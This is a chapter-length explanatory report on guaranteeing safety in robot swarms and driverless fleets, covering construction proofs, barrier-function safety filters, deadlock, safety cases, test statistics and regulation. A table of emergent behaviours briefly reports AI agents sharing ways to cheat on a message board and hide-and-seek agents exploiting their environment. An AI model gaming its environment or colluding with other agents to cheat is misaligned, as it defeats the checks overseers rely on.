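### Builders with a guarantee

The research described so far starts with a swarm algorithm and tries to prove properties of it. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes a system, TERMES, that starts with the desired result instead. A user specifies a structure, and a program generates rules under which small climbing robots are guaranteed to build it. The robots have no central controller and do not send each other plans. Each one decides whether to add a brick based on the bricks around it.

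The program, a compiler, turns the structure into a map seen from above. Each square has a target height and arrows marking one-way connections to or from its neighbours. The robots can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so the compiler makes sure that a passable route leads from the entrance through every square to an exit. The robots also cannot squeeze a brick between two others, so each row must grow outwards from its first brick. The arrows may not form a loop. If no valid map exists for a given starting brick, the compiler reports this.

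The arrows leave much undecided. A robot carrying a brick may take any permitted route. It may raise the stack it is standing on only if that stack is below its target height and two conditions hold:

- every stack with an arrow leading to this one is either higher already or finished
- every stack to which this one leads is equally high, unless the design calls for a cliff between them

The robot then steps forward and puts the brick on the stack it has just left.

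Suppose three stacks in a row should end up one, two and one brick high, and the first brick is in place. The robots must add a brick to the middle stack, then one to the last stack, then the second brick to the middle. If they built the middle stack to full height first, the drop behind it would be two bricks and no robot could get down. The rule prevents this without any robot having the whole sequence.

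Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following the rule will complete the structure correctly. They showed that the robots never build anything that blocks a route, never leave a gap they cannot fill, and do not interfere with one another as long as they keep their distance.

The last step is to show that the rule can never forbid every remaining brick. If it did, each unfinished stack would be waiting for an unfinished neighbour. If that neighbour is further along the arrows, it is lower, and if it is further back, the two are equally high. Heights therefore never rise along a chain of waits. The chain could return to its start only if all its stacks were the same height and each was waiting for the one behind it. That would require the arrows to form a loop, which they never do, so the chain must end at a stack where the rule allows another brick.

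This argument covers every order in which the robots might act, without a computer having to list them. TERMES is therefore the strongest evidence that group behaviour can be guaranteed in advance. The building sequence is emergent and differs between runs, but the robots always end up with the same structure.

The guarantee has several conditions. The compiler must find a valid map, which in the worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of squares. The robots must count their steps, judge neighbouring heights and place bricks without error. Someone must keep supplying bricks, which people did by hand in the laboratory. The proof rules out only deadlock. A robot that always chose a finished branch would carry its brick past the unfinished ones forever, so completion requires that the robots eventually try every route. The physical system had three robots and 48 bricks,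 so the guarantee for larger teams rests on the proof alone.

According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, one robot breaking down or leaving does not affect the others. That is convincing for a robot that leaves, but one that breaks down on a path one brick wide would presumably block those behind it, much as stopped Waymos blocked other Waymos.

Werfel and colleagues also designed rules for building structures without a predetermined layout. In one version, robots extend a network of paths and turn corners at random, so the final layout is unpredictable. Before laying a brick, a robot checks that the surrounding area is empty. This keeps every aisle at least two bricks wide, which is enough for two robots to pass, so the network can grow without a deadlock. The designer of a hospital fleet needs the same kind of guarantee that robots will always leave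 enough room to pass, but doesn't need to predict where they will be.

### What changes when robots learn

These proofs assume that each robot follows a small, known state machine that never changes. They also assume simple surroundings, accurate sensors and signals, and other robots that behave as modelled. Learned policies break these assumptions in different ways.

| Learned policy | Assumption it breaks |
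|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek seekers that rode on boxes | The model includes every way of moving. A designer who assumed that agents move on the floor would have left this one out. |
| Racing drones that crashed near an erratic opponent | Other robots behave as the model says. |
| Robots that evolved to stop flashing near food | Signals keep their meaning. |
| Humanoid boxers with free control of each joint | A robot has a short list of possible actions. |
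| Language models choosing among ten letters | A robot has few states. A memory of five encounters can take ten billion forms. |
| Any fleet that keeps learning after release | The rules stay the same. |

Group behaviour can sometimes be proved even when the policy is learned. An automated search produced the gathering policy of Gauci and colleagues, which was simple enough for Steinberg and Solovey to prove where it fails. Proof is difficult for policies that use a large neural network to respond to many continuous measurements.

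A proof about one small neural network quickly becomes harder when it has to cover a group. Many networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If we know which units are active, meaning that they pass on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can analyse easily. But a network with 50 such units could have up to 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of active and inactive units, about a million billion. In a group, the number of units to consider is multiplied by the number of robots and the number of steps. Three robots with 50 units each, followed for ten steps, have up to 2<sup>1,500</sup> combinations, or more than 10<sup>451</sup>. This is an upper limit, because many combinations can never occur, and a good checker can rule out large numbers of them together.

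Learned policies often choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what the robot senses. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano observe that verifying swarms of such robots for every group size is also undecidable, and they offer a procedure that settles only some cases.

The TERMES proof is short because people found the right statements about heights and arrows. AI agents like those that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might find the statements needed for a fleet far faster than people can, which may make more proofs practical. But each proof would still depend on an accurate model of the robots. A proof that assumes perfect sensors would not apply to robots with dirty cameras.

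A designer can also avoid analysing the network by proving that the group is safe whichever permitted action the network chooses. In TERMES, the proof that no robot builds an impassable cliff holds for every permitted route. A neural network could therefore choose the routes without invalidating that proof, although with a badly trained network the robots might never finish the structure. Zhao and colleagues' robot cars choose from eleven actions. A model checker could let each car take any of the eleven at any moment, and a safety property that held in that model would hold for every policy the cars could learn.

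The disadvantage is that many useful properties do not hold if the robots may take any action on the list, including driving at each other. The designer then has to forbid some actions in some situations, such as entering a junction while another robot is in it, and prove that the remaining actions are safe. The proof applies to the real fleet only if something outside the network stops any robot that chooses a forbidden action.

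## Enforcing safety limits while robots run

A designer who can't predict what robots will do can still set limits in advance and use a safety filter to enforce them. The filter sits between a robot's policy and its motors. It corrects any command that would break a limit and passes the rest on unchanged.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes several ways to correct an action. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement, also called shielding, swaps an unsafe action for a verified one, as when Zhao and colleagues' robot cars stopped instead of making a dangerous move. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, so a robot going slightly too fast only slows down slightly. Many projection filters use a control barrier function.

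### Two robots on a collision course

Suppose two robots must keep their centres at least a distance D apart. If d is their current distance, let

h = d² − D².

This number is positive when the robots are far enough apart and negative when they are too close. A rule that acted only when h reached zero could come too late. A control barrier function therefore limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks:

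dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ (gamma) is a fixed positive number. If h always falls as fast as this allows, it equals its starting value times e<sup>−γt</sup>, which approaches zero but never gets there. Robots that start far enough apart therefore stay far enough apart.

Suppose D is one metre, γ is 0.5 per second, and two robots are two metres apart. Then h is 3 and may fall by at most 1.5 per second. Each robot's policy commands it to move straight towards the other at 0.5 metres per second, which gives a closing speed of one metre per second. When robots approach head-on, h falls at 2d times their closing speed. Here that would be 4 per second, so the filter has to change the commands.

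The filter selects the permitted speeds that differ least from the commands, measured by the sum of the squared changes. The closing speed can be at most 1.5/4 = 0.375 metres per second, so each robot slows to about 0.19 metres per second. A tenth of a second later they are 1.96 metres apart, and the filter lowers the permitted closing speed to 0.363 metres per second. After ten seconds they are about 1.01 metres apart and have almost stopped.

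Movement at right angles to the line between the robots does not change h at that moment, so the filter does not alter it. The guarantee holds whether the command comes from a handwritten rule, a neural network or a newly emerged tactic, as long as the robots move and measure distances as the designer assumed.

*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that depends on enforcing safety limits while its robots run. Researchers elsewhere send in programs for its small wheeled robots, and a barrier filter changes the robots' commands only when a collision is imminent. In one demonstration, ten robots swapped places with the filter running.

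### From two robots to a hundred

Real robots need time to brake. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) therefore limited the closing speed to

√(2(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>)(d − D)),

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the robots' greatest accelerations. If each can brake at 0.25 metres per second squared and D is one metre, they may close at one metre per second when they are two metres apart, but at only 0.32 when they are 1.1 metres apart. The barrier function is now this maximum minus the actual closing speed.

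A group needs one such limit for every pair of robots, so 100 robots need 4,950. But Wang and colleagues proved that a robot can ignore any other robot beyond a certain distance, because nothing the two do in the next instant could break their limit. Each robot can also run its own filter if the two robots in a pair divide the duty to avoid each other, with the more agile robot taking the larger share. The earlier *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) showed how robots can do this without being told how hard their neighbours can brake.

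A central computer took 12 milliseconds to correct all the commands for 20 robots and 238 milliseconds for 100. A robot running its own filter took six milliseconds in the group of 20 and eight in the group of 100. Distance limits don't become exponentially more complex to enforce for each robot as the fleet grows, because only a limited number of robots fit near any one robot. They are an exception to the claim in *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, that the complexity of assuring each drone's safety grows exponentially with the fleet.

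Wang and colleagues tested the filter by sending robots straight through a crowded centre to the opposite side. Twenty simulated robots and eight real ones all arrived without colliding. The simulated robots were much slower near one another when each ran its own filter, because a filter has to intervene earlier without central coordination.

### Barrier functions that a network learns

Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for drones with complicated dynamics and limited thrust. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to act as the barrier function and another to choose the actions. Both accept any number of neighbours, so the researchers could train them with eight agents and test them with 1,024.

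When Zhang and colleagues packed 1,024 simulated agents into a small space, more than 80% never collided, so up to about 200 did. In roomier spaces with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. Six real drones swapped places 32 times without hitting each other, but that result is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per trial.

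Zhang and colleagues also proved that a single barrier function of this kind can guarantee safety for a group of any size. The guarantee applies only if the function meets the barrier condition everywhere, which they acknowledge is difficult, if not impossible, to verify for their network. The collisions in their dense groups are therefore consistent with the theorem. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that estimates how long two aircraft have before they collide. If the network sometimes overestimates this time, the guarantee is lost. A network that could only underestimate it would restore the guarantee but make the aircraft more cautious.

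### Filters for drivers trained together

Xu and colleagues added filters to jointly trained driving policies. They deliberately chose ten bad policies and ran them in simulation with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at a junction. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs. The collisions in the table include those with lane boundaries.

| Filter | Collisions per kilometre | Switches to emergency braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
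|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 3.3 |

A filter that looks one step ahead can permit an action that is harmless now but leaves the vehicle moving so fast that no braking or steering it is capable of will be safe at the next step. The filter by Xu and colleagues permits an action only if every vehicle could afterwards brake to a standstill along its route without hitting anything, so braking always remains a safe option. Model predictive shielding makes a similar check but brakes fully whenever a command fails it, whereas Xu and colleagues' filter looks for the permitted command closest to the original.

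Another filter, which looked a fixed time ahead, also had no collisions, so it would have passed a test that counted only collisions. But in 14 of its 60 runs, the vehicles entered a state from which emergency braking would not have kept the required clearances.

Policies trained to avoid unsafe actions still needed the filter. Xu and colleagues trained other policies with a penalty for actions that the barrier condition would forbid. Without a filter, these policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other map. The filter prevented all collisions by the bad policies on both maps. In a comparison with 1,264 recorded human drivers over 115 kilometres, filtered policies had no collisions and a 14% shorter median travel time.

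These results depend on every vehicle cooperating and moving exactly as the model predicts, and on messages about positions and routes arriving reliably and without delay.

### A field test with eight drones

Outdoor radios do not meet that last condition, as Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) found in a field study, *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They flew eight drones with cheap onboard computers, satellite positioning and low-power radios. Of the 330 recent swarm papers they surveyed, only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% flew more than three drones.

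In their method, each drone calculates and broadcasts a box every half second. The box should contain everywhere the drone could be in the next four seconds. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. The method does not use a barrier function.

Phillips and colleagues tried to force collisions by ordering all the drones to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened, and avoided every one. This is strong evidence that the drones can avoid this type of conflict, though a true miss rate of about 2% could still produce 140 successes in a row. The average also doesn't show how short the shortest warning was.

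The radios were a greater problem than the computers. Only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. Most took less than a second, but the slowest took about 2.8 seconds, long enough for a drone to travel 28 metres at its top speed of ten metres per second. In the first round of flights, two of the eight drones had much more variable delays than the rest, although all eight had the same hardware and software. The researchers calculated that the onboard computer could check boxes from almost 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would fail with far fewer.

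Phillips and colleagues reason that if 40% of messages get lost, the chance of losing five in a row is only about 1%, so they recommend checking often enough to send five messages before a predicted collision. This assumes that losses are independent, which would not hold if interference silenced the whole fleet's radios for two seconds. Their formula for the interval between checks also adds the message delay instead of subtracting it, which would let a fleet with slower radios check less often. Subtracting a delay of 2.8 seconds from the four-second forecast leaves 1.2 seconds, enough time for three messages at half-second intervals. The chance that at least one arrives is about 94%, not 99%.

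### Deadlock behind a perfect safety record

The two robots in the worked example end up about a metre apart, facing each other and almost motionless. The filter has enforced every distance limit and prevented a collision, but it has also caused a deadlock, and in a corridor too narrow for passing the robots will stay there.

Deadlock becomes more common as robots crowd together. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller share of agents reached their goals as the group grew, and they suspect deadlock was the cause. In the same tests, nearly all agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached their goals, but they collided far more often. *FORMULA* (2026) notes that safety limits can stall a team in a narrow passage even when the robots could physically drive through. It proposes shifting a stalled robot's intended path until the conflict eases.

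Wang and colleagues use something like a traffic rule. When a robot has stopped although its policy commands it to move, the filter nudges it to the left. Since every robot turns the same way, they circle past one another clockwise. This works if each robot still has some permitted movement and room on its left, which a narrow corridor doesn't provide. The robots may also keep moving without making progress, because the filter has no information about their destinations.

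Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prevent deadlock by design where corridors cross. A table of numbers specifies how strongly each robot should yield to each other robot. If one robot has precedence over all the rest, and every robot would start moving from a standstill if unimpeded, the controller always commands at least one stopped robot to accelerate. The order of precedence is only a preference. When the robot with precedence braked to a halt ten metres before the crossing in a simulation, the other robot went first.

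The remedy has several drawbacks. A central computer has to collect every robot's position and speed, which makes it a possible common cause of failure. The robot that yields takes longer. The safety margin has to be larger than the robot's radius divided by sin(ψ/2), where ψ (psi) is the angle between the corridors. That is 1.4 times the radius for corridors at right angles and 5.8 times at 20 degrees. The margin grows without limit as the angle approaches zero, so the method doesn't work for robots that meet head-on in a single corridor. One of them has to reverse, or the operator has to make the corridor one-way. Rostomyan and colleagues simulated only two robots. If one breaks down inside the crossing, the other waits safely at the edge, perhaps for a long time.

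### When every action breaks a limit

A robot that is driving at one metre per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs a metre to stop. If a person steps out of a doorway 0.6 metres ahead and the robot can't swerve, it has no safe action. Limits can also conflict with each other. If other robots are closing in from both sides, a robot may be able to keep its distance from one only by getting too close to another. *A Temporal Barrier Framework* adds random disturbances as a reason a robot may have no safe action. In the Melbourne accident, wind above the drones' limit might have left them with no safe command.

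The remedy is to tighten the limits earlier, so that braking always remains safe. A robot that could see only 0.6 metres ahead would have to pass that doorway at no more than 0.77 metres per second. Wang and colleagues designed a filter that works this way and brakes whenever it finds no other permitted action. When two simulated robots passed each other, it altered their commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the standard filter. The same idea eliminated collisions for Xu and colleagues' vehicles.

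A safety filter that brakes robots works only where stopping is safe. A drone over a crowd can't switch off its motors, and a taxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. Rostomyan and colleagues warn that emergency braking can itself cause deadlock. If many robots brake for the same reason, the filter may turn a small disturbance into a mass stall, as the safe stops in Wuhan seem to have done.

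### Harms that cannot be written as limits

The filter can enforce a limit only if it can calculate h from what the robots measure and the robots' actions can change h. Limits on distance, speed, height, force and battery charge usually meet both conditions. The filter cannot enforce a rule such as "Do not spoil another robot's work", because no sensor measures that.

Some requirements on the whole group can become limits that robots enforce as they run, if they share more information. In the cloakroom, robots could obey the swarm's limit on close approaches to people by sharing a running count, but they would then depend on the network that carries it. For very large swarms, *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) defines barrier functions on the density of robots instead of on each pair. A designer could use one to cap crowding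 outside a doorway. The paper's rules for individual robots match the density limit only when the swarm is very large, so they guarantee less for a dozen robots. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) describes a similar filter, still under development, that takes no more computation for a large group than for a small one.

Whether a filter would have blocked the emergent behaviours in earlier experiments and incidents depends mostly on whether the harm appears in a measurement.

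| Behaviour | A possible limit | Would a filter have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers riding on boxes | Height above the floor | Yes |
| Hiders pushing seekers into a corner | Distance between robots | Only direct pushing. In one version of the game, the hiders pushed with a long box. |
| A racing drone forcing its rival into a gate | Distance to other drones and to the gate | The crash, if the drones could brake or turn in time, but not the blocking |
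| Robot cars raising a block in an opponent's way | None that would still let them build | No |
| Robots that stopped flashing near food | A fixed pattern of flashes | Yes, but the designer would have had to see the need for it |
| Gridlock among crowded robots | Number of robots in an area | Not with distance limits, which can make it worse |
| Taxis waiting for remote help in a blackout | Number of cars waiting | No, because a stopped car cannot shorten the queue |
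| Agents sharing ways to cheat on a message board | None based on position or speed | No. This needed control over communication. |

A filter enforces only the limits that someone has written. A designer could easily have written the limits on height and distance before training, but a limit on contact between robots and the boxes they push is much less obvious.

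## Testing a fleet and arguing that it is safe

After writing limits for a fleet and finding a way to enforce them, a designer still has to show that the fleet is ready for use. Engineers set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fleet's safety case has to cover the group as well as each robot.

### Six stages for a swarm

*AERoS* describes how to build a safety case for a swarm while developing the swarm. Engineers add evidence to the case at each of six stages and return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

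| Stage | What the engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | List the hazards | Robots might block a critical path |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits | Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery area |
| 3. Data | Decide what the tests must cover and what each robot may know | Tests include slopes of up to 20 degrees, and robots share data only within five metres |
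| 4. Behaviour | Write or search for a policy for the individual robots | Robots collect and deliver jackets |
| 5. Verification | Check the group against the requirements | A mathematical model estimates how long robots stand still |
| 6. Deployment | Install the policy on real robots and test again | The first tests take place in a storage area, away from emergency routes |

The second stage produces several limits on the whole group:

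- At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area. A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for more than ten seconds.
- If half the wheels fail on half the robots, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10%.
- Fewer than five robots may ask trained staff for help at the same time.
- One trained person monitors between five and 20 robots.

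None of these limits describes a particular pattern of behaviour. Gridlock, a deadlock in a corridor and robots clustering for no good reason would all break the 10% limit if enough robots were involved. A monitor that counts stationary robots would detect all three without identifying the cause.

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote the limit on requests for help almost three years before similar requests overwhelmed Waymo's assistants in the San Francisco blackout. Keeping to the limit is harder than writing it, though. If a power cut leaves ten robots in need of help, at least six have to wait, and the limit does not specify where they should stand while they do.

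The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the size of the fleet. One stationary robot is 20% of a fleet of five, so the limit allows none there, but it allows four in a fleet of 50. The robots the team later used for its tests are 25 centimetres wide, so four side by side span a metre, enough to block a doorway. The designer therefore needs a separate requirement for the fire exit.

### The cloakroom on trial

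In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of the swarm. Five robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets, and took them to a delivery area along one wall. In one corner, a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres represented the space in front of a fire exit. No robot was supposed to enter the red zone, and no more than one to be in an amber zone around it.

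The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a simulator with realistic physics and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The swarm broke the fire-exit requirement in both simulators and on the real robots.

| Average time per trial | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
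| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The requirement concerns behaviour that was partly predictable from the robots' policies alone, although Abeywickrama and colleagues present it as emergent behaviour that nobody could have predicted that way. The robots moved at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit, so a single robot would have wandered into the corner sooner or later. The proposed remedy is a radio beacon at the exit and a rule that robots stay away from it, and writing that rule does not require predicting the swarm's movements.

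The comparison with the simulator is more worrying, because the simulator was too optimistic on all three measures. Its largest error, a factor of four, was on the only measure that involves more than one robot. That factor is rough because there were only five physical trials, but a designer who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the crowding near the exit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem, in a case study of robots that capture space debris.

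Measuring a real swarm is also difficult. The team tracked the robots with cameras around the arena so that faults in the robots' own sensors could not distort the results. But the cameras could lose sight of a robot when it drove under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds. A robot counts as stationary after ten seconds, so the tracking could have missed a breach of the 10% limit.

### Ten questions before deployment

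*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy a swarm. Four cover whether the use is ethical and legal, whether engineers can analyse failures, and whether users can intervene. The other six cover three kinds of risk, each for a single robot and for the swarm. Hunt and Hauert try out the list on imaginary "bubblebots", 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour.

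| Risk | A single bubblebot | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird or fish might eat it | Many robots might gather in one place and damage boats |
| Harmful behaviour | A flickering light might alarm people | The swarm might fail to detect pollution |
| Malicious interference | Someone might reprogram it | Someone might add robots that give false readings |

The answers can conflict. Hunt and Hauert suggest letting users intervene with a broadcast message that stops the bubblebots and sends them all to one area of the harbour for collection. But they also warn that robots gathering in one place could damage boats. The emergency procedure could therefore cause the harm that another safeguard is meant to prevent, so engineers need to compare their answers.

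The checklist also has no question about what the robots share. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, describe swarm robots as typically identical, and identical robots share every fault in their software. The paper, which builds on the checklist, argues that a swarm has no common point of failure because its control is completely decentralised. Decentralised control removes the risk of a central computer failing, but not the risk of a software fault that every robot shares. An eleventh question could be "What might make every robot fail at once?"

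Official standards offer little help with groups of robots. *AERoS* criticised existing standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots, for covering only single robots. The new 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and one for the installation around it. An installation can contain several robots, but covering it falls well short of limiting how a hundred robots may crowd a corridor. Winfield and colleagues recommend the British standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, which guides designers through 20 ethical hazards. They think its method works for swarms, but designers have to add the swarm-level hazards themselves.

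Driverless cars have no single standard either, as the California Department of Motor Vehicles acknowledges in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its latest rules. The department therefore asks each company to describe its safety case, including the standards and methods it used. This lets a company choose methods that suit a large fleet, but doesn't guarantee that it will examine the fleet as a whole.

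### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet has the same chance p of failing in every trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find out how high p could plausibly be after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

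| Trials without a failure | Failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | below 45% |
| 140 | below 2.1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.0001% |

Even if the five physical cloakroom trials had all gone perfectly, they would have been consistent with a swarm that fails almost half the time. In the 140 trials, Phillips and colleagues forced drones into conflict outdoors, and they conclude that their results indicate "a sound method for assured swarm safety". That conclusion is too strong for a fleet that meets many conflicts. If its drones came into conflict 1,000 times a year, a 2.1% failure rate would mean 21 failures. They also conclude, more cautiously, that their system needed data from extensive field experiments before anyone could safely deploy it at full scale.

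Tests must be very long to show that a harm is rare. One cloakroom requirement allows fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second, which in practice means none. The swarm would have to run for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without such a collision to show that the daily chance of one is below 0.1%.

The formula applies only if the trials are independent. If 1,000 driverless taxis drive for three days without trouble, the 3,000 car-days may be close to 3,000 trials of how one car copes with ordinary streets, but they are only three trials of what the whole fleet does on a bad day. Three clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Similarly, 3,000 runs in one simulator all share any errors in how it models friction or radio delays, and another 3,000 runs would not reveal them.

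The result also applies only to the fleet size tested. Suppose failures happen when two robots get in each other's way, and every pair is equally likely to cause one. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and 100 robots form 4,950. A failure rate of 0.1% per evening with ten robots would then become about 10% with 100. The rate could rise even faster if the larger fleet crossed a threshold like the one for gridlock.

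### Searching for behaviour that nobody expected

Ordinary tests check for hazards that someone has already listed. In the 2018 paper *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors Given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Daniel Brown and colleagues used a method called novelty search to look for hazards that no one had listed. Their simulated robots resembled the one-bit gathering robots of Gauci and colleagues.

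After simulating a policy, the program summarises what the group did in five numbers, such as the robots' average speed and how scattered they are. It then compares these numbers with those of behaviours it has already found:

novelty = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>k</sub>) / k,

where d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>k</sub> are the distances to the k most similar earlier behaviours. If k is three and the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. If they are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it is 0.7, and the program is more likely to keep the policy and try variations of it. It does not reward the robots for completing any task.

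The search rediscovered gathering and a behaviour in which robots chase one another in a circle. It also found three behaviours that nobody had known to be possible with a single one-bit sensor: following walls, spreading out, and milling around a common centre as some ants and fish do. In 2023 Connor Mattson and Brown replaced the five fixed numbers with a measure of similarity that the program learned partly from people's judgements of which behaviours looked alike. In simulations of two robot designs, this version found a wider range of behaviours than the earlier method.

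Finding a harmful behaviour in such a search proves that it can happen, at least in the simulator. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the fleet is safe. None of the five numbers records where the robots are, so a cluster in front of a fire exit gets the same numbers as a cluster in the middle of the room. If the program has already found one, it will count the other as a repeat. The designer could add the distance to the exit as a sixth number, but would first have to realise that the exit matters. People who judge similarity by eye may also overlook this.

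The 3/n formula doesn't apply here, because the program does not choose its trials at random. It concentrates on policies that looked unusual, so finding no failures in 3,000 of them doesn't put an upper limit on how often a fleet will fail. Brown and Mattson varied the robots' policies, but an operator who has already chosen a policy needs to vary the operating conditions. The same method could search through crowd sizes, broken robots and blocked corridors, though it would still miss hazards that the simulator leaves out.

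### Growing a fleet in steps

Since tests of ten robots reveal little about 100, an operator can add robots gradually and measure the group at each step. The final stage of *AERoS* calls for tests in realistic places where someone can shut down the whole swarm in an emergency. It also calls for engineers to write down beforehand how they expect the real fleet to differ from the tested one. If the real fleet differs in a way they did not predict, the operator has a reason to stop adding robots.

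The most useful measurements are group quantities, such as the share of robots standing still, the number waiting for help and the deliveries made per robot. An alarm at 5% stationary robots would give staff time to act before the fleet reached the 10% limit. Hunt and Hauert recommend keeping short recordings of what each robot sensed and did, similar to those from an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigators after an incident.

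Growing a fleet gradually can reveal problems that build up slowly, such as falling output as robots crowd together, but it can miss problems that need a rare trigger. Waymo's fleet had grown for years before the blackout, and normal operation had not shown how many cars would request help at once. Each stage of growth therefore needs a drill as well as a period of normal work. An operator could switch off the server, block a corridor or make every robot request help at once, in a closed area or in a simulation that includes the human staff.

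After the blackout, Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, and Philip Koopman argued that permits should depend on fleet size. Insurance Journal reports that both want robotaxi operators to meet additional requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

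This is a sensible use of fleet size, because the same overload does far more harm when it strands 700 cars than when it strands 70. But a single threshold would be crude, since an operator just below it would have proved nothing and one just above it might never have to prove anything again. Requiring a drill each time the fleet doubles would work better. A company growing from 100 cars to 3,200 would run five drills, which is not a heavy burden for a company with thousands of cars.

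### California's rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each phase of testing requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. One car could drive all 50,000 miles, so the requirement does not test a group. For single cars, 50,000 miles without a given kind of failure shows that the failure happens less than about once every 17,000 miles.

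Several other duties do apply to fleets. They appear in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and the first two took effect on 1 July 2026:

- When emergency officials mark an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.
- Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
- The company must report every quarter on cars that became stuck.
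- The department can order a company to run fewer cars in a given area.

The telephone rule addresses the dispatchers' long waits on hold during the blackout, but a prompt answer only helps if the person who answers can get the car moved. The two-minute rule has a similar weakness, because the deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car stuck at a junction waiting for an assistant may not be able to obey.

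The quarterly reports should make it easier to tell whether a hundred stops were spread over a season or all happened on one evening. Companies have not always volunteered such figures. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo said little about the blackout in public remarks to state regulators three weeks later. According to SFCTA, company representatives at the city's March hearing also declined to say when they would increase capacity to improve response times.

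The rules do not do what Cummings and Koopman asked for. A company has to apply for an amended permit before it raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, extends its hours, enters a new area or adds a new model. This provision doesn't cover adding more cars, so a company could go from 100 cars to 10,000 in the same area without a new application under it. The department can shrink the fleet only after it has found a problem.

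San Francisco officials had already raised this gap with the state's other regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. They asked the commission to reconsider its approval of Waymo's commercial service, partly because the approval set no limit on fleet size. By August 2026 both state regulators had cleared Waymo to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California as far as the Mexican border, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). The company said it would expand gradually.

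### China's rules

China has directly regulated one fleet-wide quantity, the ratio of remote safety staff to cars. Guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow driverless taxis to rely on remote staff in designated areas, with at least one person for every three cars. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 taxis that queued for help in a blackout would need about 333 people. If each request took ten minutes, they could answer about 2,000 an hour, just enough for a blackout that affects every car.

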